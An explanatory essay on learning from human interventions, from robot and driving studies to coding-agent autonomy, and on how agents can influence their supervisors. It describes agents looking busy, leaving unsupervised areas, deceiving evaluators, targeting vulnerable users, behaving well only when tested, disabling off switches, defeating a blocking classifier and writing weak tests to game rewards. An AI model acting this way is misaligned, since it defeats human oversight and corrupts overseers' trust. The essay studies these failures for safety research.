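Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at 0. The table applies the formula to the agent that can work, work slowly, idle or break something. The supervisor would always choose to work and correctly expects the agent to repeat the action shown.

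| Expected action | Value gap | Probability if c = 1 | Probability if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0 | 16% | 0.1% |
| Slow | 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% |
| Idle | 1 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Break | 6 | 100% | 99.9% |

When c = 3, the supervisor behaves much like one who stops only Break. But the curve never becomes completely flat, so Idle still draws more interventions than Work, and always working is the only policy that minimises them. This is encouraging for training on interventions, because even a reluctant supervisor can provide a faint but usable signal.

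When a supervisor intervenes based on a mental model of the robot, the probability of intervention depends on what the supervisor expects, so it is the same whatever the robot then does. As with a late intervention, an algorithm that judges steps individually can't tell which action was at fault. A robot that has just improved may also keep triggering interventions until the supervisor notices the improvement.

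To fit the model, Korkmaz and Bıyık train two neural networks on the same data, one for the policy the person would follow and one for the person's expectations of the robot. They assume the person chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q), so the difference between two actions' log probabilities equals the difference between their values, and training does not require Q itself. Training adjusts both networks to predict when the person intervened, using every step, including those without an intervention. It also adjusts the policy network to match what the person did at the controls. The policy network then becomes the robot's new policy, so this method recovers the person's preferences without maximising the non-intervention reward.

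Korkmaz and Bıyık set the effort cost c by hand for each task rather than learning it, and in the simulations they tuned it to keep interventions below 30 per cent. If a supervisor seldom steps in because the controls are awkward, but the designers set c as though taking over were easy, the learner will infer from the lack of interventions that the supervisor liked what the robot was doing.

In simulation, the method matched or beat every alternative, including RLIF, but the comparison favoured it because the simulated supervisor intervened according to the same model that the learner was fitting. A study with ten people and a real robot arm tested the model more fairly. The participants watched three attempts by the initial policy, then supervised the arm as it tried to put a block through a matching hole. Nobody told them how often to intervene, and they did so about 30 to 40 per cent of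 the time. The model predicted their interventions better than a rule that always predicted no intervention, and better than an ordinary neural network trained on the earlier rounds.

That is reasonable support for including expectations and effort in a model of supervisors. But the model uses only the current state, whereas people in the records of Teegavarapu and colleagues seem to respond to the last several steps. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge this limitation and note that a person may wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking over. They also assume that people's expectations of the robot are accurate, and leave the effect of wrong expectations to future work.

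### What it means when nobody steps in

Any method that learns from interventions has to interpret the much longer periods without them. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, assume that the supervisor has some set of "good enough" states and actions in mind. The supervisor never intervenes while the robot stays inside this set, takes over as soon as it leaves, and steers it back. The learner can then sort the recorded steps into three groups, and it fits a cost for each state and action that respects them:

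- Steps well before a takeover were good enough, so their cost must be below a threshold.
- The last steps before a takeover were bad, so their cost must be above the threshold.
- During the takeover, the person's action must have a lower cost than the alternatives.

This assumption is stronger than RLIF's. In RLIF, a step without an intervention can still lose value if it tends to lead to an intervention later, whereas Spencer and colleagues label the step itself as acceptable. If the supervisor misses a mistake or notices it too late, it therefore goes into the data as an example of good behaviour, unless it falls within the last few steps before the takeover.

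Spencer and colleagues prove that a learner can nearly minimise the time it spends outside the acceptable set, even if emergency stops are its only feedback. Whether this makes the robot useful depends on what the supervisor counts as acceptable, which the theorem takes as given.

Korkmaz and Bıyık interpret the same lack of intervention more cautiously, as a sign that the expected improvement wasn't worth the effort of intervening. This seems closer to how people behave, but it requires an estimate of that effort. Neither model includes a supervisor who wasn't looking. In that case, a step without an intervention provides no information, and a learner that counts it as approval will be too confident in what the robot was doing.

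### Supervised driving

Spencer and colleagues tested their assumption on a one-tenth-scale car that had to turn a sharp corner in a corridor. In *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), the longer journal version of the work, they explain that they told the human expert to intervene as consistently as possible, based on collisions and jerky steering. They labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, mainly because the car's controller planned 15 steps ahead, a span usually much longer than the expert's reaction time.

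The car learned to turn the corner without collisions after 1,120 steps, with the expert in control for 311 of them. HG-DAgger needed fewer steps, 560 in total and 223 from the expert, but its final policy weaved from side to side, and its steering was about 60 per cent jerkier than with the other method. The likely reason is that HG-DAgger learned mostly from recoveries, which are jerky, while the other method also learned from the smooth driving during which the expert did not intervene.

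In simulation, Spencer and colleagues also varied how bad an action had to be before the supervisor took over, and an intermediate threshold worked best. A very strict supervisor prevented the car from making mistakes it could have learned from, and a very lenient one gave it almost no feedback. A third experiment, on a simulated racing track, used a supervisor whose judgements differed greatly between situations that looked alike. The learner improved quickly at first but plateaued before it performed well. They suggest that a novice human supervisor might have a similar effect.

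The results with the small car show what is possible with a consistent supervisor, but they can't show that safety drivers are consistent, because the driver was told to intervene consistently. The experiment also didn't measure whether the driver responded to the value of the car's actions or to a simpler cue, such as the distance to the wall.

Inconsistency between drivers also causes a problem when people compare the safety of different cars by counting takeovers, or disengagements. Suppose two identical cars each make ten serious mistakes over the same distance. One safety driver catches nine of them and also takes over five times without good reason. The other catches four and never takes over unnecessarily. The first car has 14 disengagements and the second has 4, although the second was more dangerous to be near because six of its mistakes went uncorrected. Leaving out the unnecessary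 takeovers doesn't solve the problem, because the count is still 9 against 4.

Easy roads also lower the number of disengagements without any improvement in the car, so the number depends on the car, the driver and the route. This matters less in training than in comparing companies, because one driver can supervise one car on a fixed set of routes. But a driver who pays less attention on some kinds of road will teach the car less about those roads.

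### Users of coding agents

Coding agents provide records of intervention during ordinary work rather than experiments. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer. By default it asks for approval before running a command or changing a file, but users can let it approve everything automatically. They can also interrupt it while it works.

Anthropic studied how people use these controls in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder. That share exceeds 40 per cent by 750 sessions, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

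A person who approves each action in advance can block a bad one before it starts, while someone who has switched off approvals has to step in later. More frequent interruptions by experienced users therefore don't show that the agent behaves worse for them. But the difference in approvals can only be part of the explanation. If both kinds of session have the same number of turns, and each kind has a fixed interruption rate, the reported figures would require interruptions in about 1 per cent of turns with manual approval and 21 per cent with automatic approval. A difference that large seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more readily or give the agent harder work. The Decoder mentions more ambitious tasks as one possible reason for the general growth in autonomy.

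The move to automatic approval is also an imperfect measure of trust. Some users may simply be adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences as they get to know the product, according to a copy of the study published by The Greek Courier.

Approval also doesn't always mean that the user checked the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. An approval late in a long session may then mean only that the user clicked the button. A learner that treated it as a judgement that the action was good would count missed mistakes as good work, most often for users who had already seen the most requests.

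For coding agents, the intervention rule doesn't stay fixed, at least over the months in which a user gains experience. Interruptions could still be useful for training. An agent can't choose its users, so if experienced users interrupt everything a little more often, the ranking of policies stays the same. The ranking would change if experience also altered what users object to, for example if they came to tolerate messy code but not slow work. The reported rates don't show which of these happens, because they don't measure whether the interrupted work was worse than the rest. They do show that two versions of an agent can't be compared by how often people interrupt them unless the users, their settings and their tasks are also comparable.

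## When the agent can influence the supervisor

An agent can affect whether the supervisor steps in by changing what the supervisor sees, what the supervisor expects of it, or whether the supervisor can act. The guarantees don't cover this because they assume a fixed intervention rule that responds to the true value of each action in every state the agent can reach.

An agent that can influence its supervisor can lower its intervention rate by doing the task better, by appearing to do it better, or by making the supervisor less likely to intervene however it behaves. Designers want only the first, but the reward for avoiding intervention is the same for all three.

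### A workshop and a store room

Suppose a robot has a job in a workshop, where a supervisor stops it whenever they see it idle. Working earns the robot a task reward of 1. It can also idle, look busy or leave for a store room, each for a reward of 0. The supervisor can't tell looking busy from working, and sees nothing wrong with leaving. The store room has no work and no supervisor. There the robot can idle, break things for a reward of −5 a step, or return to the workshop.

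| Behaviour | How it affects interventions | Interventions | Proxy return | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle in the workshop | | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Work | Does the task better | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Look busy | Appears to do it better | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Leave, then idle | Makes intervention impossible | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Leave, then break things | Makes intervention impossible | 0 | 100 | −495 |

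The last four behaviours tie exactly, so more data wouldn't help the learner choose between them. False alarms make things worse because they favour leaving over working. If the supervisor wrongly stops the robot on 1 per cent of steps in the workshop, working draws one intervention in total, on average, and leaving draws 0.01.

The store room still fits the form φ(s, a), as a state where φ is always 0, but it breaks the premise that the supervisor objects to bad actions everywhere. A supervisor who knew the true value of every action would have objected at the door, because even leaving and coming straight back wastes two steps and has a value gap of 1.99. Looking busy has a true value gap of 1 and an apparent gap of 0. The bound for a fixed tolerance already allowed for such misjudgements, but training makes them more harmful than random errors because it can settle on the actions that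 the supervisor overrates.

### Judging from what is visible

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of behaviour and an algorithm learns a reward from their choices. In the paper's model, the human sees only observations of what happened and forms a belief about the rest. The perceived return of a sequence of states is the average true return of all the sequences the human thinks might have produced those observations. The human tends to choose the sequence with the higher perceived return.

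Suppose the same states always produce the same observations, and the algorithm wrongly assumes that the human sees everything. With unlimited comparisons, it then trains the agent to maximise the average perceived return J_obs instead of the true return J. The two are related by

J_obs(π) = J(π) + over(π) − under(π),

where over(π) is the average amount by which the human overestimates the return, counting underestimates as zero, and under(π) is the reverse. The main theorem follows in three steps:

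1. Let π̂ be a policy that maximises J_obs but not J, and let π⋆ be one that maximises J but not J_obs.
2. Then π̂ has a higher perceived return than π⋆ and a lower true return.
3. The difference over − under must therefore be larger for π̂, so either the overestimation is higher or the underestimation is lower.

Lang and colleagues call higher overestimation "deceptive inflation". They call lower underestimation "overjustification", meaning that the agent gives up true return to make sure the human appreciates its work. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting reporting on last week, when a 15-minute report would have left time to plan the next week.

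Lang and colleagues also simulated an assistant that installs software while a human sees only the log. When the human was 90 per cent confident that a silent log meant success, the trained agent skipped part of the installation, and the human overestimated its return by 4.5 on average. When the human was 10 per cent confident, the agent did the installation but produced a long log that the human would rather not have read. An algorithm that knew the human's beliefs found the best policy in three of the four cases tested, including these two, but the researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck.

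Knowing the supervisor's beliefs isn't always enough to identify the reward, because different rewards can lead to the same feedback. Suppose the workshop supervisor thinks a robot that seems to be working is really working nine times in ten and only looking busy the rest of the time. If the reward is 1 for working and 0 for only looking busy, the supervisor's feedback reveals only the weighted average, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Rewards of 0 for working and 9 for only looking busy would give the same average, so the feedback doesn't rule them out.

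The theorem concerns comparisons, but the proof also works for interventions if their expected number falls linearly as perceived return rises. However, the theorem excludes ties, which are common with intervention signals, so it misses some of the worst cases. For example, if the workshop supervisor fully trusts appearances, they overestimate by 100 the return of a robot that only looks busy. This robot's behaviour meets neither definition, because it looks no better than a robot that works.

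The result also depends on the human's beliefs not changing with the agent's policy. An ideal reasoner who knew the policy would estimate its return correctly, so J_obs would equal J. Lang and colleagues leave out agents that influence the human directly, for example by reporting on their own work.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on the reactions of simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when doing so earned better feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. At that rate, a reviewer who read 20 random conversations would have only a one in three chance of seeing any with a vulnerable user. The users were simulated and gave feedback instead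 of intervening, but the experiment shows that a model can learn to treat supervisors differently according to how they react.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Other work tries to stop interruptions from influencing what an agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) assumes that the designers have written a correct task reward and want to be able to interrupt the agent during training. When they interrupt it, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as backing away from a cliff, with probability θ. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the best one for the uninterrupted task, even as θ approaches 1.

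One example has two states and a discount factor γ of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 0.9 per step, or move to the second state and earn 1. It can keep earning 1 per step there, but an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If the probability of interruption, θ, is at least 0.5, moving is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that treats interruptions as part of the task learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it.

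Whether this happens depends on how the algorithm updates its action values:

- Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), using the best action in the next state.
- Sarsa moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ Q(s′, a′), using the action that actually comes next.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. An interruption changes the agent's next action, which Sarsa uses in its update and Q-learning doesn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update instead uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy. The proofs require a finite number of states, a way to get from any state to any other, and enough uninterrupted steps for the agent to keep trying every action. The last condition means that the probability θ has to approach 1 slowly.

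A safely interruptible agent learns to ignore interruptions, whereas an agent trained with the non-intervention reward learns only from them. Using Q-learning doesn't make an agent ignore interruptions once they are in the reward. If the only reward in the two-state example were −1 for each interruption, even a Q-learning agent would stay in the first state.

### Overrides that depend on the whole policy

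*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any rule for overriding an agent's actions. The environment executes an action drawn from a distribution P_A(a | π, s), which can depend on the agent's whole policy π, so the analysis covers a supervisor who tests the agent before trusting it.

In one experiment, an agent chooses between a task in simulation and the same task in reality. Completing the task as intended earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. Before the real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, for a reward of −3. One time in ten, the environment switches the agent's choice of task.

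| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Sarsa with the agent's own next action | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Sarsa with the executed next action | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
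| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 runs. Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by their total reward, learned to behave well only while being tested. Q-learning earned the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because the supervisor can easily see its attempts to exploit the flaw.

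Ignoring overrides also has a drawback, because an algorithm that ignores the supervisor's changes to its actions also ignores damage that changes them. Two other tests showed this. In one, an agent could disable its off switch, and in the other, it could drink whisky that made its later actions partly random. Only the algorithms that disabled the switch avoided the whisky. The theory behind these results covers agents that store a separate value for each state-action pair and keep trying every pair, so it may describe large neural networks less well.

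A supervisor can also respond to past conduct without running a separate test. Suppose the supervisor checks every step at first, but only one step in 100 once the robot has worked for 100 steps. Working for 100 steps and then idling forever leads to 0.37 discounted interventions, while always working leads to none. The relaxed checks weaken the signal but don't change which policies maximise it, so always working is still better, though by a tiny margin. If the supervisor instead stops checking altogether after those 100 steps, neither policy leads to any interventions, so both maximise the signal, even though idling after 100 steps earns a task return of 63 and always working earns 100.

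### Who gets the blame for a takeover

A takeover can help an agent if the supervisor carries it past a difficulty. Suppose a robot faces a corridor of 30 steps in which the supervisor takes over on 10 per cent of steps, however well the robot drives. If the robot tries to drive through, it faces 3 interventions on average. If it instead swerves at the entrance, the supervisor always takes over and drives it to the far end, after which there are no more interventions. Ignoring the discount, whether swerving is the better choice depends on how the algorithm assigns credit.

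| What the algorithm records | Drive through | Swerve at the entrance |
|---|---|---|
| The action the robot proposed, with the whole takeover as its result | −3 | −1 |
| Each action that was executed, with the robot's own policy assumed to continue | −3 | −1 − 3 = −4 |

If the algorithm treats the takeover as a result of the robot's proposed action, the robot learns to swerve, because provoking one intervention avoids three others. If the algorithm instead records each executed action separately, it doesn't credit swerving with the results of the supervisor's driving. It estimates how well the robot would do by continuing on its own, so provoking a takeover always adds one intervention. This matches Langlois and Everitt's observation that Q-learning does take an override into account if the data contain the original action.

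RLIF learns from the executed actions, including the supervisor's. But Luo and colleagues chose a learning algorithm that values the next state by what the current policy would do there, so RLIF gives the robot no reason to swerve. The robot would have a reason to swerve if a Sarsa-like algorithm followed the executed actions through the takeover. It would also have one if the supervisor picked it up and carried it, because the data would contain no action for the carrying and the move would look like part of the environment.

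RLIF's theory and algorithm don't match, though. In the theory, the supervisor judges the action the agent is about to take, but the algorithm penalises the step before the intervention. If the supervisor blocks an action before it happens, that action never enters the data, and the algorithm penalises the previous step instead.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when an agent would want to leave a human free to stop it. A robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot wants to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain about U.

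Suppose the robot thinks U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 6, because the human prevents the bad outcome. In general, waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad for the human (Theorem 1).

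The advantage of waiting shrinks when the human makes mistakes. If the human decides correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 10q − 4, so the robot prefers to wait only if q is above 0.6. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, q has to be above 0.95. In this example, the human must be right more often than the robot expects its own best guess to be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that is driving a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

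The result depends on the robot's objective. The robot treats the human's decision as evidence about its real objective, so information that leads to a shutdown is still useful. An agent trained only to avoid interventions has no such uncertainty, because avoiding them is its whole objective. In the same game, acting before the human can respond leads to no interventions, while waiting leads to an expected 0.4. The agent never prefers to wait, however unsure it is about U, because U isn't part of its reward.

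Later work varies the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study humans with limited rationality and conclude that an AI system must be uncertain about human utility to leave its off switch alone. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the setting to many states, and the agent's incentive to ask a human comes from the rewards it learns from, not from built-in uncertainty. An intervention signal could use this idea by not penalizing the agent when a human refuses its request for permission. This would give the agent a reason to ask, but it might ask about everything.

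Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies reduces the value it produces, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. Their game lasts for only one decision and gives the robot no other source of information. A robot that could learn about U in another way might prefer to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

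### Approval over a short horizon

One way to remove the incentive to prepare for less supervision later is to stop training the agent on later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine a planning horizon of one step with approval from an overseer who looks further ahead. The agent chooses the action that maximises

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

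In the workshop, the overseer doesn't intervene on the current step whether the robot works or leaves. But the overseer can foresee that the robot will be useless in the store room and approve less of leaving, and the robot gains nothing from being unsupervised there. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when choosing an action, the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives now, so the method doesn't help against looking busy, which deceives the overseer in a single step.

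In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the first step depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Over ten runs with each method, ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write simple tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from whether success in the second step could reinforce choices made in the first.

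In a second test, an agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. It earned 1 for each box and lost 0.01 for each step. The camera ended the episode after one box, but an agent that interfered with it could push in a second, which increased the total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. The agent did the intended task with accurate approval and a horizon of one step, but it interfered with the camera when the horizon was long enough. When approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with large errors, it performed well without interfering at some horizons.

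A short horizon has an obvious drawback when an agent is trained on interventions. In the braking example, the penalty for an intervention would not discourage the earlier speeding, so the overseer would have to disapprove of the speeding when it began. The method therefore assumes that people can see trouble coming, which is a stronger assumption than that they can recognise it when it arrives. It also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was a more suitable first step.

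Showing overseers the results may improve their estimates, but it can also bring back the original problem. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of an agent took over, the trained agent learned to exploit the copy's behaviour. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes the extreme case of this problem, in which approval depends so heavily on outcomes that the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

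### Inspecting the results later

Supervisors can also judge the agent after seeing the results of its work. *RLHS* (2025) applies this to chatbots that give advice. Users normally rate such a chatbot right after the conversation, which can train it to make them too optimistic about its advice. In *RLHS*, a model simulates what happens after the user follows the advice, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing the simulated outcome.

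Later inspection would help in the workshop, where finished work is hard to fake by looking busy. Suppose the supervisor raises false alarms on a share f of workshop steps, including the step on which the robot leaves. A later inspection detects each step without useful work with probability q, and each detection counts as an intervention. The expected totals are then:

- working: 100f
- looking busy: 100f + 100q
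- leaving and then idling: f + 99q

Working is better for the agent than looking busy if q, the share of wasted steps that the inspection catches, is above zero. Working is better than leaving only if q is larger than f, the share of good steps that trigger false alarms. If f is 5 per cent, for example, the inspection must catch more than 5 per cent of wasted steps. Reducing false alarms is as useful here as inspecting more often.

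Inspection takes time, and the agent learns less easily from penalties that arrive long after its actions. The supervisor also needs evidence that the agent can't influence. Farquhar and colleagues argue that feedback based on outcomes gives an agent a reason to shape those outcomes over several steps. They prefer feedback based on the supervisor's predictions, combined with other ways of catching single-step deception. The choice between the two kinds of feedback depends on whether the supervisor's prediction or the later evidence is harder for the agent to influence.

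### Keeping interventions out of the reward

Designers can also use interventions only for safety and train the agent on a separate task reward. With an algorithm such as Q-learning, the agent can then learn the task as if nobody would interrupt it again. The robot in the workshop would gain nothing by looking busy or leaving, since neither earns task reward.

In Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues, which Langlois and Everitt cite, the agent learned to defeat the classifier that blocked its catastrophic actions. It had a direct reason to do so because it was penalized for each blocked action.

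Using a separate reward requires somebody to provide one. Orseau and Armstrong assume this reward is correct. When it contains an exploitable flaw, as in the simulation experiment, Q-learning keeps trying to exploit the flaw however often the supervisor intervenes. The agent also learns nothing from the supervisor's judgement about which actions are bad. Designers who turned to interventions because they couldn't write a good task reward would therefore still need one.
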